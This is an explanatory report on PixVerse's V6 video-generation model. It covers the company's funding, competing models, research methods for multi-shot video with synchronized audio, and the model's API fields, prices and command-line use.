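# PixVerse V6: the video model launched in March 2026 and the evidence on what it can do

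## What PixVerse launched in March 2026

PixVerse V6 is an AI model that generates short videos with sound from a written description or a still image. The company PixVerse released it on 30 March 2026. Customers pay to generate clips on the company's servers and cannot download the model. Clips run from 1 to 15 seconds, according to Cloudflare's developer documentation page *Pixverse v6*.

In its launch announcement PixVerse (2026) made four claims that matter most for judging the model:

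1. V6 can turn a single prompt into a short film with several shots.
2. V6 generates the sound at the same time as the picture, so the user needs no separate audio step.
3. Camera movements come out more accurately, and with fewer visual errors, than in earlier versions.
4. Characters hold an emotion more reliably, and their faces and body language stay continuous through scene changes.

Claims 1 and 2 concern what V6 can do at all, and a handful of clips would settle them. Claims 3 and 4 compare V6 with its predecessors, so checking them requires many clips from each model and an agreed scoring method. PixVerse promised "measurable improvements" in camera work and character performance but included no measurements in the announcement.

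The company also claimed that V6 produces more realistic collisions between objects, steadier action sequences, and accurate text in the picture in English, Chinese and other languages. Developers can run V6 from a command line, and PixVerse says this works with coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex (AI systems that write and run software for a user).

PixVerse acknowledged that V6 struggles with precise control of direction in complex scenes and with consistency across large changes of space, and said all current video models share these weaknesses. The second probably shows most in multi-shot video, which PixVerse was promoting, because a jump from a wide view of a room to a close-up in its far corner is a large change of space.

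### Shots, sound and kinds of input

A prompt is the text, sometimes with images, that tells a model what to generate. For a short advertisement it might read:

> Shot 1: wide view of a tent on a ridge at dawn, wind in the canvas. Cut to shot 2: close-up of a woman's hands pouring coffee from a green steel flask, steam, the sound of pouring. Cut to shot 3: the woman, in a red jacket, drinks, looks out over the valley and says, "Still hot."

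A shot is a stretch of video from one continuous camera view. The camera may pan, follow someone or push in during a shot, which ends only at a cut, an instant jump to another view. A multi-shot video is a single generated clip with two or more shots joined by cuts. With a model that makes only single shots, the advertiser would generate three clips separately, hope that they match, and join them in an editing program. A multi-shot model has to keep details consistent across the shots itself. The flask must stay the same green, the sleeves in the close-up must belong to the red jacket, and the light must still look like dawn.

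Native audio is speech, effects or music that the model generates together with the picture. In the example, the native audio includes the wind, the pouring and the spoken line. The woman's lips also have to move in time with her two words. The older method is to generate a silent clip and add sound afterwards with another tool.

Users can also supply different inputs. Text-to-video generates a clip from a written prompt. Image-to-video starts the clip from a supplied image, such as a photo of the flask standing outside the tent. In reference-to-video, the clip must keep the look of people or objects in supplied images but need not start from any of them. For example, a flask photographed on a white table can appear in the woman's hands. The difference matters to a flask maker who wants to sell their own product, because text-to-video generates an invented flask.

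According to PixVerse's *Changelogs*, V6 reached the company's programming interface on 29 March, a day before the press release. Developers could use text-to-video, image-to-video, "transition", which fills in the video between a given first and last frame, and "extend", which continues an existing clip. V6 lacked reference-to-video at first, although the previous model, V5.6, had gained it on 12 February. PixVerse had added it to V6 by May.

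### The company

PixVerse is both the product's name and the name the company uses abroad. The company's Chinese name is 爱诗科技, which ifanr's *爱诗科技PixVerse R2 破解Scaling难题* (2026) gives in English as AIsphere, and in China the app is called Paiwo AI. Wang Changhu founded the company in April 2023. He had led visual technology at ByteDance, where he built its visual algorithm platform and worked on TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin from their beginnings, according to *1.5亿用户、4000万美元ARR，爱诗科技迈入AI视频“决赛圈”* (2026), by the business column 朝阳资本论. The Decoder's *PixVerse's $2B valuation shows investors still believe AI video generation has room* names Jaden Xie (Xie Xuzhang in Chinese coverage) as the other founder. Chinese business reporting places AIsphere in Beijing, but PixVerse issues its press releases from Singapore, where it had recently opened a global office when it announced its March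 2026 funding.

Ant Group and other investors put more than $43 million into the company in late 2024, and a further round in March 2025 brought the total for this first series to more than $55 million, according to DealStreetAsia's *Alibaba leads AI video creation platform PixVerse's Series B funding*. Alibaba then led a $60 million Series B round in September 2025. Zhang (2026) reported in *AIsphere Raises USD300 Million, Most by a Chinese Text-to-Video Startup, Report Says* that a smaller round of 100 million yuan (about $14 million) followed in October.

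The Series C round, led by the private equity firm CDH Investments, closed less than three weeks before V6 appeared. PixVerse's *All News* dates the announcement to 12 March 2026. PixVerse called it the largest round in Asian AI video generation and said it was now a unicorn, a private company worth more than $1 billion. It did not say how much it had raised, and Lim notes in *PixVerse hits unicorn valuation with new Series C funding* that it did not disclose its exact valuation either.

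The widely repeated figure of $300 million comes from the Chinese outlet LatePost. CnTechPost's *AI video startup AIsphere raises $300 million in record China funding* (2026) and Zhang both repeat that report, so neither independently confirms it. However, LatePost interviewed Xie, who said the company had set out to raise $100 million and increased the target because demand was strong. More than 20 institutions took part, including the film and games companies Ruyi Holdings and 37 Interactive Entertainment, two funds with local government backing, and venture arms of two Singaporean banks.

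AIsphere's annual recurring revenue (a year's subscription income at the current rate) was a little over $40 million at the end of 2025, so the round raised about seven times that. Lim recalls Wang saying in September 2025 that subscriptions already covered most of the company's costs. The company counted more than 100 million registered users by then and reported 16 million monthly active users in March.

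### From V1 to V6

PixVerse names its clip generators with a V and a number. The dates below for V5 and later come from the changelogs, and the dates for V1 and V4 come from *PixVerse Releases World's First Real-Time World Model for Interactive Video* (zhangxinyue, 2026).

| Version | Release | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | October 2023 | 4K video, an industry first according to the company |
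| V2 | July 2024 | Clips of up to 8 seconds, as many as five at once |
| V4 | February 2025 | A low-resolution (360p) clip in five seconds |
| V5 | 29 August 2025 | Better motion, consistency and prompt accuracy |
| V5.5 | 2 December 2025 | Several shots, native audio, up to 10 seconds |
| V5.6 | 26 January 2026 | 1080p with synchronized sound in under a minute |
| V6 | 29–30 March 2026 | Up to 15 seconds, with the four claims above |

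阿虎 and 左卡 (2024), in *一次性生成5个8秒视频,用AI做抖音短视频不是梦?*, tested V2 on 24 July 2024 and wrote that it had come out that day. zhangxinyue's summary, from 18 months later, puts the release in February 2024, but the same-day account is better evidence. The test also shows that PixVerse was already working toward multi-shot video with V2, which could produce up to five clips in one go while keeping the style, subject and setting consistent. The clips were still separate, but a cut mostly requires keeping the subject the same from one clip to the next.

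PixVerse's growth in this period came more from novelty than from filmmaking. In late 2024 it introduced templates, ready-made effects that don't require the user to write a prompt. According to zhangxinyue, they brought in over 10 million new users within two months. One of them, the "Venom Effect", passed a billion views on social media.

V5.5 is the most important release for judging V6. PixVerse announced two main additions in its guide to the model: sound that matches the picture, including music, effects and dialogue, and "Multi-Shot Camera Control". The guide compares clips that V5 and V5.5 made from the same prompt, about a girl holding up a handwritten name sign at an airport exit. V5 produced a single silent shot, while for V5.5 the company switched on the audio and multi-shot settings. *PixVerse v5.5 vs v5* (2025), published by fal, a platform that offers both models to developers,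 also lists native audio and camera work across several clips among the new features.

The first two of the four claims do not describe a new kind of capability. PixVerse called the generation of multi-shot films with native audio from one prompt a "key advancement in V6", but it had sold the same combination since December. V6 could still improve on length, from 10 seconds to 15, and on quality. The case for V6 therefore depends mostly on claims 3 and 4 and on how well the shots and the sound hold together, which are much harder to check than a feature list. V5.6, which came between the December release and V6, is the more demanding baseline because PixVerse was already advertising that model's high place on a public leaderboard in February.

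R1, which the company launched on 12 January 2026, belongs to a separate line from V6. PixVerse (2026) described it as the first "real-time world model". A world model simulates how a scene changes in response to what people do in it. V6 turns a prompt into a finished clip of fixed length, while R1 produces a continuous stream of video with no set end, and the user can change its course while it runs. PixVerse says it made this fast enough by cutting the refinement steps for each stretch of video from dozens to between one and four.

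In *China's Response To Google's Genie*, Osawa presented R1 as a competitor to Google's Project Genie, a tool for creating and exploring virtual worlds. Xie told LatePost that the company was considering turning R1 into a video game engine. PixVerse continued both model lines, releasing V6 eleven weeks after R1 and R1's successor, R2, in September 2026.

### The market at launch

V6's headline features were no longer unusual by the end of March 2026. On 6 February Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, had announced Kling 3.0, which makes clips of up to 15 seconds with native audio in several languages, according to Bernama's *Kling AI Launches 3.0 Model* (2026). The Decoder's *Chinese AI video model Kling 3.0 takes another step* also lists customizable multi-shot recording among the model's features. ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 the same month. It generates sound and picture jointly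 and accepts text, images, audio and video as input, according to ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026). KrASIA's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.0* gives its limit as 15 seconds, with several shots and two-channel sound. Google had Veo 3.1, whose cheaper Lite variant makes clips at up to 1080p from text or an image, with optional native audio, according to Magnific's *Changelog*. On 24 March, six days before V6 launched, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator and app.

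Xie played down the threat from Seedance 2.0, saying in Zhang's account that it had affected AIsphere little because his company sells mainly outside China, while ByteDance's model mainly serves Chinese users. That division looks fragile. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that ByteDance also offers Seedance 2.0 through outside providers and in CapCut, the international version of its video editor.

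OpenAI's exit had little to do with PixVerse. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power on fewer products, and that Sora used a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it. Sora's downloads were also down 45 percent by January. The decision ended an agreement under which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters for AI video and invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives the closing dates as 26 April 2026 for the website and app, and 24 September for the programming interface that other businesses used. Sora was therefore still running on the day V6 launched, but anyone who had built a product on it already knew they would need a replacement.

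## How one model can generate several shots with sound

PixVerse has disclosed very little about how V6 works, and no technical report on the model appears to be public. The company's introduction to V6 covers features and prices but not the network or its training. The closest thing to a design hint is a team member's reply on the model's Product Hunt page, which says the company had been "pushing early on architectures like DiT". A DiT, or diffusion transformer, is a neural network that turns random noise into video in repeated steps, relating all parts of the clip to each other as it does so. Atlas Cloud's *Revisiting PixVerse V2 and V2.5, the 2024 Releases That Put Speed First* (2026) also describes V2 as a diffusion transformer, but it is a reseller's blog post written about two years after the release.

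The mechanisms below therefore come mostly from models whose makers have published the details. V6 probably works in broadly the same way, as most current video generators do, but any component could differ. Three of the main papers have co-authors on Kuaishou's Kling team, so they are better evidence about a competitor's research than about PixVerse's.

### Compressing video into latents

One second of silent 720p video at 24 frames per second contains about 66 million numbers, because each frame has 921,600 pixels and each pixel has three color values. Most video models avoid generating all of these directly. Their designers first train an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses a video into a much smaller grid of numbers, called latents, and whose decoder rebuilds the video from that grid. The generator then produces only latents, and the decoder turns them into pictures.

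HunyuanVideo 1.5, an open model from Tencent with 8.3 billion parameters, compresses video into a latent grid in which each cell represents a block 16 pixels high, 16 pixels wide and four frames long.

Cuts cause a problem for this kind of compression. In the flask advertisement, one block of four frames might hold the last two frames of the tent and the first two of the woman's hands, and the encoder would have to blend both shots into one cell. *MultiShotMaster* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by encoding each shot separately and then joining the latents.

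Video models don't strictly need latents. *Back to Pixels* (2026) converted the open model Wan2.1 to work directly on pixels, and human raters preferred the converted model's output to the original's. But the raters judged only the first 1.3 seconds of each video, so this doesn't show that the method would work for a 15-second clip.

### From noise to a clip

Training starts from real clips. The designers mix random noise into a clip's latents and train the network to work out how to remove it. In flow matching, the version that Wang and colleagues use, the mixture is

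$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is the latent grid of the real clip, and $\epsilon$ is a grid of the same size filled with random numbers from a normal distribution. The noise level $t$ runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). As $t$ rises, the mixture $z_t$ moves in a straight line from the clip to the noise, at the constant velocity $\epsilon - z_0$. The network sees only the mixture and has to predict that velocity. Training minimizes its average squared error:

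$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(z_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - z_0)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and $c$ is the prompt after a text encoder has turned it into numbers. The double bars and the square add up the squared errors over the whole grid, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages them over many clips, noise samples and noise levels.

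Generation follows the same path in reverse. It starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the predicted velocity until $t$ reaches 0. For example, suppose one number in the grid has a clean value of 2 and a noise value of −1. Halfway along, the mixture is 0.5 and the velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. Reducing $t$ by 0.5 gives 0.5 − 0.5 × (−3) = 2, the clean value.

The generator needs several steps because a single prediction isn't accurate enough. Many different clips could lie behind the same noisy grid, and squared error pushes the prediction toward their average, which looks blurry. Small steps let the generator settle the broad layout first and the details later. Wang and colleagues use 50 steps. Older diffusion models work in much the same way, except that the network predicts the noise $\epsilon$ instead of the velocity. The objective in *UnityShots* (Huang, Zhang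 and colleagues, 2026) still has that form.

Most systems also exaggerate the prompt's influence, a technique called guidance. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the system combines them:

$$v = v_{\text{without}} + s\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

At $s = 1$ this is the ordinary prediction. Wang and colleagues set $s$ to 7.5, which pushes the clip much harder toward what the prompt describes. Guidance done this way runs the network twice per step, so 50 steps need 100 runs.

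### Attention and the cost of length

The network that makes these predictions is a transformer. It treats each latent cell as a token, the basic unit it processes, and relates tokens to each other through attention:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The network computes three lists of numbers from each token: a query (a row of $Q$), a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$). The product $QK^\top$ scores how well each query matches each key, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query, keeps the scores in a sensible range. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and each token receives a weighted average of the values. Attention within a frame can keep the woman's sleeves the same red, and attention across frames can keep them red as she moves. Many models bring in the prompt through a separate cross-attention layer, where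 the queries come from the video and the keys and values come from the text.

Full attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of tokens. The table applies this to 720p video with HunyuanVideo 1.5's compression factors, assuming 24 frames per second and one token per latent cell. The first frame has its own latent frame, and each later group of four frames shares one.

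| | 5-second clip | 15-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Video frames | 121 | 361 |
| Latent frames | 31 | 91 |
| Tokens per latent frame (80 × 45) | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Total tokens | 111,600 | 327,600 |
| Pairs of tokens to compare | 12.5 billion | 107 billion |

Tripling the length gives 2.9 times as many tokens but 8.6 times as many pairs. Total computation increases by a factor between those two, because other parts of the transformer process each token separately. These sequences are not unusually long for the field. 智东西's *全球首个千亿级MoE视频模型开源！Sand.ai给视频生成Scaling找了条新路* (2026) gives a figure of hundreds of thousands or even a million visual tokens for a clip of a few seconds.

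By the same arithmetic, three separate 5-second clips would need about 37 billion comparisons in all, while the single 15-second clip needs 107 billion. Nearly all of the extra comparisons are between tokens in different shots, and these can keep the flask the same green from one shot to the next.

Developers can reduce the computation in several ways. HunyuanVideo 1.5 skips many less useful comparisons and uses a second network to enlarge its output to 1080p. The Chinese start-up Sand.ai also lists a separate upscaling stage for 30-second 1080p clips in *MAGI-2* (2026), its 24 November announcement of its largest model. MAGI-2 has 480 billion parameters but uses only about 28 billion at a time. V6 also outputs 1080p, but it is unknown whether it generates video at that resolution or enlarges a smaller clip.

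### Sound and picture together

The older method of adding sound to a finished silent clip works worst for speech. If the video model generates lip movements that don't match any particular words, no later soundtrack will fit them. *MAVIN* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared six two-stage pipelines of this kind with four existing models that generate sound and picture jointly. On a lip-sync score where higher is better, the pipelines got 1.9 to 2.3 and the joint models 3.7 to 4.4. The pipelines didn't produce intelligible speech, so the researchers couldn't score their word accuracy.

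Liu and colleagues' own system, MAVIN, uses twin streams, one transformer for video and one for audio. Audio has its own autoencoder and its own noise, but both streams go through denoising together, at the same noise level. The training loss simply adds the two errors:

$$\lVert v^v_\theta - (\epsilon^v - z^v_0)\rVert^2 + \lVert v^a_\theta - (\epsilon^a - z^a_0)\rVert^2$$

The superscript $v$ marks video and $a$ marks audio. Cross-attention layers connect the streams, so audio and video tokens can draw on each other. This keeps sounds in time with actions, and syllables with lip movements, because neither stream is finished when the other uses it. Early on, the sound of pouring and the shape of the falling coffee are both rough, and over the remaining steps each can shift until the sound starts when the coffee hits the cup.

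A model can also process sound and picture as a single sequence, as 智东西 reports the preview version of MAGI-2 does. Audio and video tokens go through the same layers, so the attention that links one frame to the next also links a frame to its sound, without a separate connection between two streams. A twin-stream model is more practical in one respect, because its developers can start from working video and audio models. It is unclear which design synchronizes sound and picture better. Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues built twin-stream systems, but neither group trained a single-stream version of equal size for comparison.

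Scenes with several speakers are still hard to generate. ByteDance's technical report *Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes the model's architecture as "unified" and notes lip-sync errors when several people speak. Huang and colleagues report that picture quality in their videos drops when characters talk at the same time.

Cuts complicate sound generation because sounds often continue across them. The wind on the ridge should not stop when the picture cuts to the woman's hands. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Stateful Relational Scripts with a High-Quality Dataset*, built a training set of 100,000 clips to address this problem. The clips average 8.6 seconds and contain about five shots each, so a continuous sound usually has to carry across several cuts. The accompanying scripts list each voice and sound once for the whole clip, then record for each shot whether it starts, continues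 or changes. A model trained on ordinary captions would have to infer whether "wind" in shot 1 and "wind" in shot 2 refer to the same sound.

### Where to cut

If every token in the clip can attend to the whole prompt, content from one shot leaks into the others, so coffee may appear in the view of the tent. The usual remedy is to split the prompt. Wang and colleagues write one global caption that describes the characters and the setting, plus a caption for each shot that refers to the characters as "Subject 1" and so on, so the red jacket needs describing only once. *Mask2DiT* (Qi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) had already tied each segment of a video to its own text by restricting attention.

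MAVIN does this with a small change to the attention formula:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + \log M\right)V$$

$M$ is a table of ones and zeros with a row for each video or audio token and a column for each word token of the prompt. A one leaves the score unchanged, because $\log 1 = 0$. A zero makes the score minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. All video and audio tokens can attend to the global caption, but only video tokens in shot 2 can attend to the caption for shot 2. Only audio tokens in the interval when a character speaks can attend to the description of that character's voice.

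Liu and colleagues tested the model without this routing. The score for making cuts as scripted fell from 0.989 to 0.558, and the score for speech falling in its planned interval fell from 0.793 to 0.582. The lip-sync score fell only slightly, from 6.06 to 5.83. This pattern makes sense because the routing specifies when the woman should speak, while the links between the streams match her mouth to whatever she is saying.

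MAVIN's large lead over other models on the cut and speech-timing scores deserves some caution, because the MAVIN paper introduced those scores and took the test clips from its own dataset. The comparison of MAVIN with and without routing is more convincing, since both versions are given the same test.

Position codes can also mark a cut. Attention alone doesn't account for the order of tokens, so transformers attach a position to each one. The common method, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions in time, height and width. The match between two tokens then depends on the distance between them, and nearby tokens tend to influence each other more. If the positions continue evenly across a cut, the model treats the last frame of one shot and the first frame of the next like any other pair of neighbors, and tends to join them smoothly.

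Wang and colleagues insert a gap at each cut. A token's time position becomes $t + i\phi$, where $t$ is now its place in the sequence of latent frames, $i$ is the shot number, counting from 0, and $\phi$ is a fixed shift of 0.5. If shot 0 ends at position 10, the next latent frame is at 11.5 instead of 11. The shift adds no parameters, and the user can choose the number of shots and the length of each.

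The shift reduced the average gap between the requested and actual cut times from 4.68 frames to 1.72, or about a tenth of a second at the model's 15 frames per second. Gemini 2.5, used as a judge, also rated the story as more coherent (0.695 against 0.645). But the score for keeping the scene consistent fell slightly, from 0.455 to 0.447. The paper explains that the version without the shift often barely cuts at all, and shots that hardly differ look very consistent. When comparing multi-shot models, including V6, a good consistency score can therefore mean that a model failed to change the view.

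Both methods require the times of the cuts, which most users don't write in their prompts. MAVIN first uses a language model to turn a loose prompt into a timed script. When Liu and colleagues removed that stage, accuracy on cuts fell to 0.623, almost as far as when they removed the routing. A commercial service's apparent skill at directing may therefore come partly from a language model that rewrites the prompt before it reaches the video model. Whether V6 has such a stage is unknown.

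### Why faces and rooms change after a cut

Within a shot, each frame is almost identical to the one before it, which helps the model keep a face the same. A cut removes that similarity, and the prompt can't replace it because "a woman in a red jacket" describes millions of women. A model that generates two shots separately will therefore produce a different woman in each.

Wide shots make this worse. In the 720p grid from the earlier example, a face 32 pixels across covers about four tokens in each latent frame, while a face 480 pixels across covers about 900. When the advertisement cuts from a distant figure to a close-up, the model has to generate nearly all the details of her face from scratch, and it may generate different details in the next close-up.

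Rooms change from shot to shot for a related reason. Each shot shows only part of a room, and these systems keep pictures of the room rather than a floor plan. When the camera turns around, the model generates a new opposite wall, and it can repeat that wall later only if it still has access to the shot that showed it. PixVerse admits that V6 is weak at staying consistent across large changes of space, and this is probably a large part of the reason.

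The most direct method is to generate all the shots in one pass, with attention running between them. Huang and colleagues place Kling and Seedance in this group. Token counts limit this method, because each added shot increases the computation needed for all the others. The alternative is to generate one shot at a time and carry some memory forward. A user couldn't easily tell which method produced a finished clip, so V6 could use either.

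UnityShots, Huang and colleagues' system, takes the second route, on top of an open twin-stream model with 22 billion parameters called LTX-2.3. It keeps two small memories. The short-term memory holds the last four latent frames of the previous shot, which carry the action and lighting across the cut. The long-term memory holds two latent frames and starts from the opening shot. At each cut the system blends in a little of the latest shot:

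$$L_{\text{new}} = z\,h + (1-z)\,L_{\text{old}}$$

$L$ is the long-term memory, $h$ is the end of the previous shot, and $z$ is larger for a harder cut but always stays below 1, so no single cut can erase the opening from memory. Position codes start the current shot at time position 0 and put the memories at positions 120 to 127, far enough away that the model doesn't treat them as neighboring frames. UnityShots supplies the same sample of the speaker's voice at every shot. It leaves background music to a separate track, on the grounds that music develops independently of the cuts.

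The authors removed each memory in turn and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the results from 1 to 5:

| Version of UnityShots | Narrative coherence | Story | Character | Cultural detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 4.45 | 3.60 | 4.40 | 4.20 |
| Short-term only | 4.30 | 4.04 | 4.18 | 2.93 |
| Long-term only | 3.95 | 3.97 | 4.22 | 3.27 |
| Both | 4.95 | 4.80 | 5.00 | 3.33 |

Either memory alone made the characters less consistent than no memory. (The paper's text reports that character scores improved, but its table shows them falling.) Only the combination helped, but fixed references seem to suppress cultural details that the model would otherwise have drawn from the prompt. I'd be wary of the smaller differences, because the judge received only eight still frames from each sequence and the test used a subset of the benchmark.

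The design of the long-term memory matters most in longer sequences. A network that learned how strongly to use that memory performed about as well as one with a rule fixed by hand on sequences of three or four shots. With six or more shots, its coherence rating was 0.29 lower and its story rating 0.50 lower, because it had gradually learned during training to ignore the opening shot.

In *GroundShot*, Lai, Shao and colleagues (2026) leave the video model unchanged and control the reference images it receives. They argue that a whole frame is a poor reference because it mixes a person with the furniture and everyone else in view. Their system cuts out each person and object separately, and uses an image editor to erase the people from a frame, leaving a clean picture of the room. It also generates shots out of story order. For the flask advertisement, it would probably make the third shot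 first, because that shot shows the woman's face clearly, and use it as the reference for the other two. Once the system has a good reference for a character, later images can supplement it but never replace it.

The main score on the paper's own benchmark of 54 scripts measures how closely each later appearance of a person, object or place matches the first. The full system scored 0.426. Using whole frames instead of cut-outs reduced this to 0.332, and generating in story order reduced it to 0.355. The score matches what the method aims to improve rather closely, but the gain also appeared with three different video generators, two commercial and one open. With Kling, for example, the score rose from 0.355 to 0.414.

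StoryMem, a competing system in that test, keeps whole frames in memory. It scored highest for scene consistency (0.700, against 0.670 for GroundShot) but only 0.314 on the main score. A model can evidently keep the setting consistent while the people in it change, so a single "consistency" score doesn't show which of the two it handles well.

### How R1 differs

R1, PixVerse's interactive model, generates video with no fixed end, so it can't denoise the whole clip at once. *PixVerse R1 Explained* (PixVerse, 2026) describes a base model called Omni that uses the single-sequence design, handling text, images, video and audio as one stream of tokens. R1 works autoregressively, predicting the next frames from those it has already made, and uses a memory of earlier context to keep objects and scenes stable.

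R1 needs so few refinement steps because PixVerse trains it to jump toward the clean result. The company also builds the effect of guidance into the network, so each step needs one run instead of two. Four steps would then take four runs, compared with 100 in the earlier example. R1 also skips some of the attention between distant tokens. PixVerse acknowledges that small errors can accumulate over a long session and that speed can make the physics less precise. R2 takes a similar approach, with what ifanr describes as a causal autoregressive layer and a separate layer for real-time acceleration. "Causal" means that each moment depends only on earlier ones.

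PixVerse contrasts R1 with "standard diffusion-style workflows" for finite clips, which is consistent with V6 being a more conventional diffusion transformer. This doesn't show whether V6 shares any components with Omni, and R1's design is poor evidence of how V6 handles cuts.

### Steering the camera and the characters

The simplest way to control the camera is through words. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 describe the camera movement in every training shot, so their model learned which patterns of motion go with phrases like "slight pan". Zhao and colleagues' scripts are more detailed, with separate entries for each shot's size, viewing angle and camera movement. Other research models take the camera's path as a direct input, which allows more exact control but takes more work from the user.

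Camera movement can be hard to control when it is described only in words. MultiShotMaster lets users draw boxes to show where a character should be at given moments, but they can only describe the camera in the prompt. If the box moves from left to right, the character could walk across the scene, the camera could turn the other way, or both could happen. Wang and colleagues found that the model sometimes matched the boxes by moving the camera and the character together. A prompt such as "the camera circles her as she walks" leaves similar room for error, and PixVerse says V6 still has trouble with direction in such cases.

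The encoder turns a reference photo of the woman into latents, which the system adds to the sequence as extra tokens without noise. The noisy video tokens can then copy her appearance through attention. To place her in the frame, MultiShotMaster also gives the photo's tokens the position codes of the box where she should appear. Each shot's tokens can attend only to the references meant for that shot. Removing the position codes lowered the match between generated characters and their photos from 0.493 to 0.425, while removing only the attention restriction lowered it to 0.468.

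With two or more characters, the model also has to give each face the right voice. MAVIN adds a learned identity label to the tokens of each character's photo and a matching label to the tokens of their voice sample, then stops different characters' references from interacting. Without this separation, faces and voices blended, and the score for keeping characters consistent between shots fell from 0.640 to 0.571. Liu and colleagues also altered the pose in the training reference photos and the words in the voice samples, because a model trained on exact matches could learn to copy the reference instead of learning what the person looks and sounds like.

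PixVerse could have improved V6's camera work and acting with or without any of these mechanisms. For example, more accurate captions on the training clips would help a model follow camera instructions even if its architecture were unchanged from V5.6.

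## What PixVerse's own documents say: features, limits and prices

PixVerse's developer documentation is far more specific than its launch announcement. PixVerse's *V6*, the model's page in that documentation, lists clips of any whole number of seconds from 1 to 15, at 360p, 540p, 720p or 1080p. The full 15 seconds are available at 1080p too. The other features depend on how the user starts the clip:

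| Mode | What the user supplies | Audio switch | Multi-shot switch | Choice of picture shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video | A prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image-to-video | A prompt and an image | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transition | A prompt, a first frame and a last frame | Yes | No | No |
| Extension | A prompt and an existing clip | Yes | No | No |

Text-to-video offers eight aspect ratios, from vertical 9:16 to ultra-wide 21:9. In the other modes, the supplied image or clip presumably sets the aspect ratio.

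The multi-shot switch, which PixVerse calls "multi-clip", is either on or off. V6 has no field for the number of shots or the time of a cut, both of which users can set in the research model MultiShotMaster. An advertiser who needs a flask to appear after exactly four seconds can only ask for that in the prompt and check the result.

Users also have to describe camera movement in the prompt. PixVerse's product page for V6 tells them to state whether the camera "pushes in, pans, tilts, tracks, or circles". The company added a separate field for camera movement to its programming interface in June 2025, according to its changelog, but V6's list of fields doesn't include one. Any text that should appear in the picture, such as a slogan on a flask, also has to go in the prompt.

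Magnific, which also offers V6 to developers, lists a setting that isn't on PixVerse's own V6 page, `thinking_type`, and describes it as "prompt reasoning enhancement". The name suggests that V6 may, like MAVIN, use a language model to rework the prompt before generating the video.

Magnific lists only two additions since V5.5: a free choice of video length, instead of 5, 8 or 10 seconds, and three more aspect ratios. PixVerse's page on V5.5 shows that it also lacked the audio switch for extensions that V6 has.

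Reference-to-video arrived in stages after the launch, and since 26 July 2026 it has accepted videos as well as images. PixVerse's *Fusion (Reference-to-Video)* sets the limit at ten images and two videos, with at most 15 seconds of video in total. V6 can copy a person, an action, a camera movement or a visual style from a reference video, or edit the video itself, for example by replacing the person in it. A flask maker could film a camera move on a phone and have V6 imitate it, which is more direct than describing it in words. The output is always as long as the longest reference video, and using video references doubles the price.

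*PixVerse AI Video Models Explained* (invideo, 2026) found no frame rate for V6 in PixVerse's publications. It also gives the maximum prompt length as 5,000 characters, while PixVerse's V6 page and Cloudflare both give 2,048. PixVerse may have raised the limit since it wrote that page.

### One request, field by field

A developer's program generates a clip by sending PixVerse's servers a short block of text. For the flask advertisement, it could look like this:

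```
{
  "model": "v6",
  "prompt": "Shot 1: wide view of a tent on a ridge at dawn ...",
  "duration": 15,
  "quality": "1080p",
  "aspect_ratio": "16:9",
  "generate_audio_switch": true,
  "generate_multi_clip_switch": true,
  "seed": 42
}
```

- `model` selects V6 from the models that PixVerse offers.
- `prompt` holds the full description of all three shots. PixVerse's *Text-to-video*, a guide for developers, recommends 25 to 200 words, and the flask prompt has 57.
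- `duration` is the length in seconds. The price rises in direct proportion to it.
- `quality` is the resolution.
- `aspect_ratio` is the shape of the picture, here widescreen.
- `generate_audio_switch` asks for the wind, the pouring and the spoken line. Setting it to false gives a cheaper silent clip.
- `generate_multi_clip_switch` allows V6 to cut between shots.
- `seed` is a whole number from 0 to 2,147,483,647 that controls the randomness of the generation. Reusing a seed with the same settings makes a result easier to reproduce, and changing it gives a fresh attempt at the same prompt.

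Cloudflare's version of the request renames the audio field and adds a "negative prompt", a description of what the clip should avoid. It has no multi-shot field, so developers who use V6 through Cloudflare may not be able to turn on the feature PixVerse promoted most.

The program also sends a secret key that identifies the customer, and a new tracking number for each request. According to PixVerse's guide, reusing a tracking number is the most common reason a job never seems to finish.

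The video takes time to generate, so the reply contains a job ID, which the program uses to check the job's status at intervals. Status 5 means the job is waiting, and 1 means the clip is ready to download. Status 7 means PixVerse's content filter blocked the clip, and the company returns the credits. Status 8 means generation failed. The API vendor Apiframe says PixVerse refunds failed jobs too, sometimes with a delay. But a clip in which the flask turns blue halfway through still gets status 1, and the customer pays full price.

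*Text-to-Video*, PixVerse's current reference page for developers, now uses a newer model, "v6-max", in its example request for a one-second, 360p clip of a glass marble rolling across a table. The sample reply shows a charge of 10 credits. The same clip would cost 5 credits with V6 without sound, or 7 with it.

### Generating clips from a coding agent

The command-line tool does the same job without any programming. PixVerse (2026), in *PixVerse CLI*, documents commands such as this one, where the file `flask.txt` contains the prompt:

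```
pixverse create video --prompt ./flask.txt --model v6 --quality 1080p --duration 15 --audio --multi-shot --json
```

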